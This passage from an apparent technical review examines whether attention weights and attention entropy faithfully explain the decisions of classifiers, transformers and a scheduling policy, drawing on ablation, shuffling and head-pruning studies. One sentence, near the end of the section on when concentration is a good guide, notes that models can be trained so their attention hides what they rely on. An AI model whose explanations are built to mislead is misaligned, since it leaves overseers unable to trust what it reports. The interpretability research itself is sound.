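The averaging network's high correlations follow partly from how its score is computed. The score is a sum of terms a × s, one per word, where a is the word's attention weight and s depends only on that word. With the weights fixed, a small change to a word changes the score by a times the change in s, so the gradient contains the weight as a factor. In the BiLSTM, changing one word also changes the vectors at other positions, which have their own weights. The comparison is therefore good evidence that mixing information across positions weakens the link between a word and the weight at its position, which is also Jain and Wallace's explanation, but it doesn't independently confirm that the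 averaging network's weights are faithful.

Noise could also lower the correlations, because most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but answer that, except on the sentence-pair task, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, although the same noise should affect every comparison. They also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words. This matters for attention–action overlap, which uses only the top k tokens, because a low correlation across the whole ranking doesn't show that those tokens are unimportant.

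Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing, but later researchers contested it. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) review the dispute in *Is Attention Explanation?* and describe a study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five established explanation methods. All of the methods, including attention, agreed only slightly with each other, so Neely and colleagues rejected agreement between methods as a test. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the test assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. A low correlation between two rankings shows that at least one of them is a poor guide to importance, but it does not show which one.

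### Shuffling the weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text, left the words' vectors unchanged and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006, even though "waste" stood out in the attention heat map and seemed to explain the prediction.

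They then compared the median change in the prediction with the largest weight in each text. If concentrated attention reliably indicated influence, shuffling the weights should change the prediction most when one word has most of the weight. But for many texts with a large maximum weight, the prediction changed very little.

This can happen because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged. Suppose the vectors at three positions would on their own give scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, which the final layer turns into probabilities of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89. Any set of attention weights, whether its entropy is zero or at its maximum, then gives a prediction between 0.87 and 0.89. A BiLSTM can easily produce such similar scores, because each vector can contain information from the whole text. Bibal and colleagues cite later work by Tutek and Šnajder, who found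 that all the tokens in such networks have roughly the same influence on the prediction.

On the Diabetes dataset, however, shuffling the weights often changed the output a lot when the network predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries strongly indicate the disease, so the predicted probability falls when shuffling moves weight away from them.

Shuffling attention weights doesn't change their entropy. Attention entropy therefore can't distinguish the diabetes summaries, where shuffling could change the prediction greatly, from the film review, where the prediction didn't change much.

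### Searching for different weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace also used an optimiser to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They allowed 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible outputs. They measured the difference between two sets of weights as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and ln 2, or 0.69, for sets that put weight on entirely different words. Replacing weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 with 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.63.

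For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when attention was peaked. Every dataset had texts where one word had a large weight, yet very different weights gave nearly the same output. Low entropy guarantees that at least one word has a large weight, so this result and the one from shuffling are the most relevant to the entropy measure. A large weight on a word, or the low entropy that implies one, does not show that the prediction depended on attending to that word.

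However, the search is weaker evidence than the shuffling, because it succeeds if it finds even one suitable alternative. Suppose three words have scores of 3, −1 and 1, and attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The weighted sum is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. Putting all the weight on the third word also gives a sum of 1, so the search finds an alternative with the maximum divergence. Yet two thirds of the possible shuffles change the sum to 2 or 0, and the probability to 0.88 or 0.50. The weights clearly matter in this network, even though a completely different set gives the same answer.

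Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly point out that an average IMDb review has 179 attention weights while the prediction is a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result. They argue that one explanation doesn't have to exclude all others, and that attention can provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

One of Jain and Wallace's examples supports this. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention is on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. The search moves it to "garden" in John's sentence, and the output changes by 0.003. Both words name the right answer, so either is enough to produce it. But the two heat maps suggest different accounts of how the network found the answer, and only the first involves the sentence about Sandra. Whether the alternative is a problem depends on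 whether the explanation should identify a word sufficient for the answer or show how the network found it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the network computes them with parameters learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce them. They acknowledge that the alternative weights might be unlikely given the attention layer's parameters. Ju and colleagues, whose paper Bibal and colleagues also review, go further and argue that altering attention weights is meaningless because the resulting network is no longer a trained model.

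This objection works well against the claim that the alternative weights are an equally good explanation, but it is less convincing against the shuffling results. Unfamiliar weights could disturb a network in ways unrelated to how it normally makes predictions, so a large change in the output would be hard to interpret. When the output barely changes, though, the simplest interpretation is that it didn't depend much on which words had the large weights.

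### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the classification datasets. In the first, they trained the same network with uniform attention weights, so that it could not learn where to attend. They reported performance as F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
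| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its F1 fell by only 0.009, barely more than the 0.008 drop for 20 Newsgroups. Dropping 20 Newsgroups removes the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's classification results, but the other datasets' correlations are only about 0.4.

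The uniform network learned without attention from the start, so the test shows whether the task requires learned attention, not whether a network that did learn attention relies on it. A network could depend heavily on its attention weights even if another could do the task equally well without them.

The second test measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the network eight more times from different random starting values and compared the attention weights with the original ones. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. On hospital summaries without a diabetes code, they often changed a lot, so Jain and Wallace's finding of very different weights for those texts is less impressive. Because of this variation, a heat map from one network may not apply to another with the same design and training data. The variation doesn't make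 attention unfaithful, though, since each network may use the words it attends to.

The third test used the BiLSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights are higher for useful words, the simpler model should perform better with the BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learns on its own.

The fourth test addressed their objection to altering weights one text at a time. They trained a whole new network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible, with a setting that controlled how much the difference counted. Unlike the optimiser, this network produced its attention weights for every text from one set of learned parameters. They then used those attention weights to guide the simple model too. The table shows the results for the setting they used in that comparison.

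| Measure | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the original network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1 of the alternative network | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Divergence between their attention weights (maximum 0.69) | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| F1 of the simple model with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| F1 of the simple model with weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
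| F1 of the simple model with the original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| F1 of the simple model with the alternative network's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the original network's weights than with uniform weights or its own, so the original weights are not arbitrary. Networks trained only to copy the original's predictions also learned similar weights, with a divergence of 0.04 to 0.10.

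However, the guidance test measures whether the weights mark informative words, not whether the BiLSTM relied on those words. A scheduler's attention could also be an excellent guide for a simpler scheduler if it merely tracked urgency.

The results for the alternative network are mixed. On Diabetes, very different attention reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, which suggests that performance depended on attention to particular words. On IMDb, the alternative network was as accurate as the original despite very different attention. When training put less emphasis on making attention different, F1 stayed close to the original on all four datasets, with attention divergences of 0.41 to 0.51. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the weights are fairly easy to manipulate, but call the effect in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search "a considerable exaggeration".

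They also argue that the alternative weights are worse explanations, because the simple model performed poorly with them on every dataset except Anemia. On IMDb, it did even worse with them than with uniform weights. But the network that produced the alternative IMDb weights had an F1 of 0.905. A network can therefore classify reviews well while giving little attention to the words that would help a simpler model, so good performance doesn't justify trusting a network's attention.

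Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction should be cautious about attention, but they disagree with the general conclusion that attention is not explanation. In a later summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they stress that whether attention explains predictions varies with the task and dataset, and they encourage researchers to test their own models.

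### Why the task matters

Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues that support this view. Vashishth and colleagues found that when a network classifies a single text, attention acts much like a gate that scales each word's vector, and its weights don't explain the prediction. When the task involves a second text, as in translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, changing the weights made performance significantly worse. The same was true of self-attention, the kind transformers use, in which tokens attend to each other.

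The reviews leave the dispute unresolved. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says it is unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Bibal and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the experiments, which often cover only one or two tasks and use different networks. They also consider how to measure faithfulness an open question.

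Their review includes a study by Meister and colleagues that is directly relevant to attention entropy. They trained networks to have sparser attention, which people often assume makes a model easier to interpret. Attention then generally correlated less with other measures of importance, and they concluded that sparsity had made it less faithful. The doubts about using agreement between methods as a test apply here too, but the result doesn't support the idea that sharper attention is a better explanation.

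### Later experiments on transformers

The correlation results seem to carry over to transformers. In related experiments, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, tested explanations of BERT's predictions on film reviews and news articles by hiding or keeping each explanation's top-ranked words. Explanations based only on attention weights did notably worse than those based on gradients or on changes to the input. Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped a great deal, and one method that did this for the attention of BERT's classification token performed about as well as SHAP. The weights therefore contain useful information, but using it requires knowing how the output responds to them.

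In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran a test like the one with uniform weights, but on networks that had already learned to use attention. For each head in BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, they averaged the attention weights over many texts. They then used this average in place of the head's own weights for every text, and trained a small classifier on the network's vectors. Performance fell by only 8% on average over six tasks. The smaller RoBERTa model's score fell from 0.91 to 0.87 for judging sentiment, but from 0.47 to 0.31 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The networks that performed best to begin with lost the most.

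The fixed weights still helped the model. RoBERTa's score for recognising names fell only from 0.92 to 0.89 with them, but fell to 0.57 when Hassid and colleagues removed the heads' contributions entirely. About 90% of the fixed patterns concentrated on a token itself or its neighbours, and some put nearly all the weight on one position. Such a head has low entropy on every text, and its output can matter, but its attention doesn't show which words decided a particular prediction.

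*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) shows the importance of the task even more clearly. It describes transformers trained from scratch with attention fixed at random values. These networks classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a standard transformer. But they found the value paired with a given key in a list with only 11.2% accuracy, compared with 100%. Clues to sentiment are spread throughout a text, so almost any mixture of words will include some. To find one pair, the network must attend to a particular place that changes with the input.

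In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the dispute to language models that predict the next word. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head, and confirmed that average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% over short distances. The change had no effect on the performance of GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, may have slightly harmed the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. Replacing such words in the text did affect predictions, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that the words matter through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive.

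That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average attention weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a much smaller change than moving most of the weight to another word. Dangal and Shakya tested each LLaMA model with only two random seeds, and they did not check whether attention had also risen at the longer distances where they found no effect.

### What carries over to a policy

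Jain and Wallace's main result was that concentrated attention can have little influence, even in networks where all the information has to pass through the attention weights. A transformer policy has more ways around any one layer's weights, so low entropy is no better as evidence of influence there. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that observing one attention pattern "does not prove it is necessary".

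These results don't show that a policy's attention is usually irrelevant. A scheduler with a few urgent tasks among hundreds of others may resemble the diabetes summaries, where a few words mattered and moving attention away from them changed the prediction, so its attention could be important. It could also resemble the film reviews if the same information about urgency reaches the final layer by many routes.

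Fu and colleagues' scheduler met more deadlines than their plain network, which suggests that attention may help with the task. But the two networks differ in more than their attention, so training the same scheduler with uniform attention weights would be a fairer comparison.

The 0.01 threshold also doesn't transfer directly to a policy, because a scheduler chooses tasks by ranking their Q-scores. If two tasks have Q-scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.02 in one can reverse the choice. If the scores are far apart, a much larger change may make no difference.

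## When concentrated attention has little influence

Counting changed decisions avoids the need for a threshold on how far an output must move. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) did this for text classifiers with five or ten classes. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier still chose the same class.

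### Erasing the most attended items

The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. Some attended to all the words of a text at once. Others attended to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and in these Serrano and Smith altered only the sentence-level attention. They erased vectors at the attention layer rather than words in the text, so they tested only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it weighs. They call this the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet.

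The researchers first erased the most attended item and, separately, a random one. Erasing the most attended item nearly always changed the output more, and where it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. This is some evidence that attention indicates which items matter. But the two effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent classifiers that attended to sentences, neither erasure changed the chosen class in about 84% to 90% of texts, even though these classifiers typically had ten sentences or fewer to attend to. This may be because several sentences in a text can each be enough to classify it, as when a question about sport mentions sport more than once.

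Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the most important items first, the class should change after few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by each weight's gradient, and ranking by the product of weight and gradient.

Attention and gradients can differ. Suppose a classifier chooses "positive" whenever the weighted sum of three sentence scores is above zero.

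| Sentence | Attention weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 |

The sum is 0.45, so the text is classified as positive. Sentence A has the highest attention weight, but erasing it raises the sum to 0.8, and the class changes only after B is erased too. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the sentence's score, so ranking by gradient puts B first. Erasing B alone lowers the sum to −0.21 and changes the class.

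Sixteen of the classifiers had an encoder, a component that mixes information between neighbouring or distant words before the attention layer. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention often did better than a random order, so the weights contained some information about importance.

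It was surprisingly hard to change the decisions of classifiers that attended to all words at once, whatever order the words were erased in. When the classifier used a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of several hundred words, including many with tiny weights, before the class changed. Erasing only the few words with large weights was often not enough.

They also warn that counting changed decisions works less well when a model has many possible outputs, because almost any disturbance might change the choice. The same might happen in a scheduler whose best Q-scores are close together.

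### Whether sparser attention singles out inputs

If low entropy is a good sign, concentrating attention should make it easier to tell which inputs a decision depends on. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, using recurrent networks and transformers on three of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. They also used a related function with adjustable sparsity.

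Their main measure is also an entropy, but of influence instead of attention. They took the size of the output's gradient with respect to each input word, rescaled these sizes to sum to one, and calculated the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. If sparse attention picked out a few influential words, this entropy should have been low in the networks with sparse attention, but it was quite high in every network and at every setting.

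Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each vector that the networks attended to was spread over the input words. The average normalised entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, so a network that attends to a single vector can still draw on much of the text. This helps to explain why concentrated attention can have little influence.

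They also write that influence spread out further as attention became sparser, but the correlations they give in support, between the setting and the entropy of influence, are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Higher values of the setting make attention sparser, so these correlations would mean that influence became more concentrated. Either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong. The finding that influence stayed widely spread holds in either case.

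The weaker correlation that Bibal and colleagues cite from this study was between attention and the importance of the input words. Attention agreed notably better with the importance of the vectors at the attention layer, so sharp attention may identify an influential vector inside the network without identifying an influential input. However, Meister and colleagues mention that Treviso and Martins, using a different measure, found sparse attention more useful for explaining decisions.

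### Attention sinks

In large language models, a head can have very low entropy because it is doing almost nothing. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the first token, on average. The table gives the share of heads that meet this definition.

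| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Most of the sinks remained when the text was gibberish, so they can't depend much on what the text means. They disappeared from three of the models when every token was the same, because every position then has the same vector and the attention that would have gone to the first position is spread across all of them.

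The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that responds to a particular kind of word has to put its weight somewhere even when the text contains no such word. If one token has a very short value vector, the head can put the weight there and add almost nothing to the network. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares several models and reports that the median length of the sink's value vector is 5% to 30% of a typical one in the same head. BERT's separator token, which has large weights on short vectors, fits this pattern, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern for background patches in image transformers.

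*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduces the effect in a single attention head. The head was trained to produce an output for some tokens and suppress it for others, which were marked with a flag. It learned to give one token a value vector of almost zero length and to attend to that token whenever it processed a flagged token.

A sink therefore works as a volume control. Let s be the sink's weight, and suppose its value vector is zero. The head's output is then (1 − s) times what it would be if the other tokens shared all the weight in the same proportions, a relation that *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls an implicit gate. Entropy falls along with the output. If H_rest is the entropy of the other tokens' weights after rescaling, the entropy of the whole set is

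H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) H_rest.

Both the output and the entropy approach zero as s approaches one. For the next table, we assume that 599 other tokens share the remaining weight equally.

| Sink's weight | Attention entropy | Output, relative to no sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.40 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3.89 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 0.23 | 2% |

Anyone who took low entropy as a sign of a focused decision would choose the last row, where the head contributes least.

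A head with low entropy can be active or nearly idle. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change in one case and almost none in the other. Its attention is concentrated in both cases, so entropy can't be used to distinguish them.

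Such heads are common in the largest models. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of the heads of LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. Entropy averaged over all the heads of such a model would mostly reflect how many were idle.

### Whether a sink has a function

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink leaves the vectors nearly unchanged. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the special token that marks the start of the text.

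Their explanation predicts more sinks in longer texts, where there are more tokens to mix. They trained small models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens, but many at greater lengths. The models reached similar prediction errors, so the sinks weren't simply a by-product of better training.

Removing the starting token from one small model's input eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. That increase overstates how much the token itself matters, because the model had been trained only on texts that began with it. A model trained without a fixed starting token used whichever token came first as its sink and had an error of 2.70. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the sink token can be important to the network as a whole even if some of the heads that attend to it are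 expendable.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) presents evidence that the sink's value vector does affect the model's output. Shrinking this vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model made the model steadily worse at predicting text. The paper attributes this to the vector's direction, which tends to oppose the value vectors of meaningful tokens and so cancels some of the noise from small attention weights. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, cites recent work in which the sink carries information about the whole input.

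Some effect of this kind is arithmetically possible. Suppose a sink has 0.9 of the weight and a vector of length 0.1, while the other tokens share 0.1 of the weight and have vectors of length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the others together contribute at most 0.10. The head's output is small compared with that of an active head, but the sink accounts for a large part of it. If the two contributions pointed in opposite directions, they would nearly cancel. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports that they are only slightly opposed, so the effect in any one head is probably modest, although it could add up over 29 layers.

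A head may attend to the first token to limit mixing between tokens or to suppress noise. Such an attention sink is a poor explanation of a decision, because a heat map would wrongly suggest that the model had based its output on that token's meaning.

### Giving heads another way to switch off

If heads use sinks to reduce their output, they should stop doing so once there is another way to reduce it. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate after each head that multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which depend on the current token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%.

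In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, and lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. Other ways of adding at least as many parameters lowered perplexity less. So the earlier models had been putting nearly half their attention on a token that needed little attention in a better design.

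*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) discusses a variant in which all heads share the same gate scores. This variant left 30.1% of attention on the first token. The result fits the explanation well, since heads that need to switch off at different times can't do so with a shared gate. The paper also notes that the evidence stops at texts of 128,000 tokens, well short of the lengths that newer models handle.

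In a gated network, a head can attend sharply to a meaningful word while its gate is almost closed, so neither the attention weights nor their entropy show whether the head is active. Another remedy adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, this reduced first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. But entropy is defined for weights that sum to one, and rescaling the weights would hide the fact that the head was nearly off.

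### Could the scheduler have a sink?

In Fu and colleagues' scheduler, the most attended token during overload must usually have been a task, because it was also the chosen action at 79% of steps and an overloaded scheduler has little reason to idle. This is evidence against the idle token being an attention sink in the row of weights they measured, although it would be a natural one because it is the only token present at every step.

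The size of the network doesn't determine whether its other rows and heads have attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in larger models and longer texts, which suggests that a two-layer scheduler needs them less, but Gu and colleagues found sinks in a language model with only 14 million parameters. Reporting the length of each head's output vector alongside its entropy would show whether a sharply focused head contributes anything.

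### Removing whole heads

Researchers can test a head's importance by replacing its output with zeros. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this, one at a time, to the 96 heads that process the source text in a large translation model. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, or 40% of BERT's, without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Removing heads one at a time understates their importance as a group, because the remaining heads can make up for the loss of one.

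In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) compared how concentrated a head's attention is with how important the head is. They measured concentration by the head's confidence, defined as its largest attention weight averaged over many tokens, and estimated importance by tracing the model's output back through the network. Confidence and importance agreed reasonably well. Heads that nearly always attended to the previous or next word had an average largest weight above 0.8 and were mostly among the most important.

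The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer. It had low confidence, so a search for concentrated heads would have missed it. In a model trained on film subtitles, when a sentence contained a reasonably rare word, this head attended most to the rarest word 66% of the time.

Voita and colleagues then trained the model to use as few heads as possible. Removing 38 of the 48 heads that process the source text lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable positional or grammatical roles were removed last.

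*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites both studies as evidence that heads with high attention are often dispensable, but it misdescribes them. It lists positional heads among the least important in the work of Voita and colleagues, who found the opposite. It also describes Michel and colleagues as comparing importance with average attention weight, but they ranked heads by the effect of removing them and by gradients. A plain average couldn't distinguish heads, since N weights that sum to one always average 1/N.

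Studies of large language models provide better evidence that concentrated heads can be unnecessary. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. One flagged heads with low average attention entropy, another those that attended strongly to the first token, and others used the length of the value vectors or of the head's output. For each input, they set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero and checked whether accuracy on MMLU stayed within one percentage point of the original.

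Flagging heads by their attention to the first token let the researchers remove 4.6% of heads on average. Using the best of the other methods for each model raised this to 12.2%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best method after seeing the results. The length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer was the best guide in eight models and among the top three in 13. Low entropy was not the best guide in any model.

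In these results, some heads with concentrated attention are idle but many matter, so low entropy alone does not show whether a head matters. Removing heads because they attended to the first token was particularly harmful in one family of models. In one model from that family, this method could remove only 1.5% of heads before accuracy fell too far, compared with 19.5% for the output-length method.

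Voita and colleagues probably found a closer link between concentration and importance partly because their measure of confidence left out the end-of-sentence token, which is a likely attention sink. They excluded it on the grounds that it "is not a real token". Their models were also much smaller than the ones Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested.

### When concentration has been a good guide

Serrano and Smith got their best results for attention after removing the encoder, so that each vector at the attention layer represented only one word. The predicted class then changed after far fewer erasures, and attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for simple encoders. Ranking words by the product of weight and gradient still often changed the decision with fewer erasures.

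Among the classifiers that attended to all words at once, those without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder. When the encoder was limited to neighbouring words, decisions changed sooner than with a recurrent encoder but later than with no encoder.

Attention has also been more informative when a few inputs decide the outcome, as in the hospital summaries where shuffling the attention weights often changed a diagnosis. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) reports that networks sometimes classified an input correctly while focusing on the wrong part of it, and that their attention was diffuse in most of those cases. In these tests, sharp attention was therefore a somewhat better sign than diffuse attention that a network had focused on the right part, though it did not guarantee this.

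All of this assumes ordinary training. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that developers can also train a model so that its attention hides what it relies on.

In Fu and colleagues' scheduler, first-layer attention would come closer to these conditions than the final-layer attention they measured. Each vector in the first layer still represents a single task, so a large weight there would at least identify which task the head was reading from.

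## From single decisions to the whole policy

Even when a head's attention influences a decision, the weights at that step explain only that decision. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018) distinguishes such local explanations of a network's output on a particular input from global explanations of what the network has learned regardless of the input.

Local explanations are less useful for an agent than for a classifier, because an action's consequences may appear many steps later. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, add that an episode of Cart Pole, a simple game about balancing a pole on a cart, can last 500 steps. Anyone explaining single decisions must first work out which ones are worth explaining.

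Attention entropy and attention–action overlap are measured at each step and then averaged over a run. Whether these averages describe the policy, and not just that run, depends on what the averaging discards and which situations the run contained.

### What averaging removes

Averaging over many steps evens out coincidences, as Fu and colleagues argue. If attention has nothing to do with the choice among five tasks, one heat map in five will still look convincing because it happens to highlight the chosen task. Over 1,000 independent steps, the average overlap would almost always be between 0.16 and 0.24, too low to suggest a strong relationship.

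Averaging also hides important differences between steps. Suppose one scheduler splits its attention equally between two tasks at every step, so its entropy is always 0.69. Another puts all its attention on one task at half of the steps, where its entropy is 0, and splits it equally among four tasks at the rest, where its entropy is 1.39. Both have a mean entropy of 0.69, although the second never splits its attention between just two tasks. Reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles would distinguish them, since these are both 0.69 for the first scheduler but 0 and 1.39 for the second.

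The loss can be more serious for overlap. Suppose a run has 950 quiet steps with an overlap of 1 and 50 overloaded steps with an overlap of 0. The average is 0.95, higher than the 0.92 that Fu and colleagues report under normal load, but every missed deadline may fall in the 50 overloaded steps, where attention never matched the choice. Separate averages for quiet and overloaded steps would reveal this mismatch.

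Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe a real policy whose fault appeared only in a minority of steps. The policy decides which of seven users a mobile base station should serve, and it should favour the group with the best signal. More than one group was present in only 17% of steps. In 72% of those steps, the policy diverted resources from the best group and caused interference. That is about 12% of all steps, a figure that understates the problem because 83% of steps had no second group to divert resources to. Jabbari and colleagues blame a fairness term in the reward, which hardly changes with a single decision once the users have transmitted a lot of data.

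### Attention that stays and attention that moves

A scheduler that always puts all its attention on task A has a mean entropy of 0. So does one that puts all its attention on A at one step, B at the next and C at the one after. To separate them, average the weights over the run first and then take the entropy:

| Attention during the run | Mean of the entropies | Entropy of the mean weights | Gap |
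|---|---|---|---|
| Always on A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On A, B and C in turn | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always equal across A, B and C | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The gap has an exact meaning. Suppose someone picks a step t at random and then picks a token i with probability equal to its attention weight, a(t, i). The gap is the mutual information between the step and the token, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For any two quantities x and y, mutual information is

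I = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], summed over all pairs of values.

Here each step has probability 1/T, each pair of step and token has probability a(t, i)/T, and each token has probability ā(i), its average weight over the run. Substituting these gives

I = (1/T) Σ a(t, i) ln [a(t, i) / ā(i)] = H(ā) − H̄,

which is the entropy of the mean weights minus the run-averaged entropy. For a run of two steps, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Jain and Wallace used to compare sets of attention weights.

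The calculation requires tokens that keep their identities from step to step. In Fu and colleagues' three-task test, each task releases a new job at regular intervals, so "task A" means the same thing throughout the run. In a queue of one-off jobs, the gap can be large even when the policy follows one unchanging rule. If the policy always attends only to the most urgent job, and 1,000 jobs take equal turns at being the most urgent, the gap is ln 1,000, or 6.91. Labeling each job by its urgency rank at that step would put all the attention on rank 1 and reduce the gap to 0.

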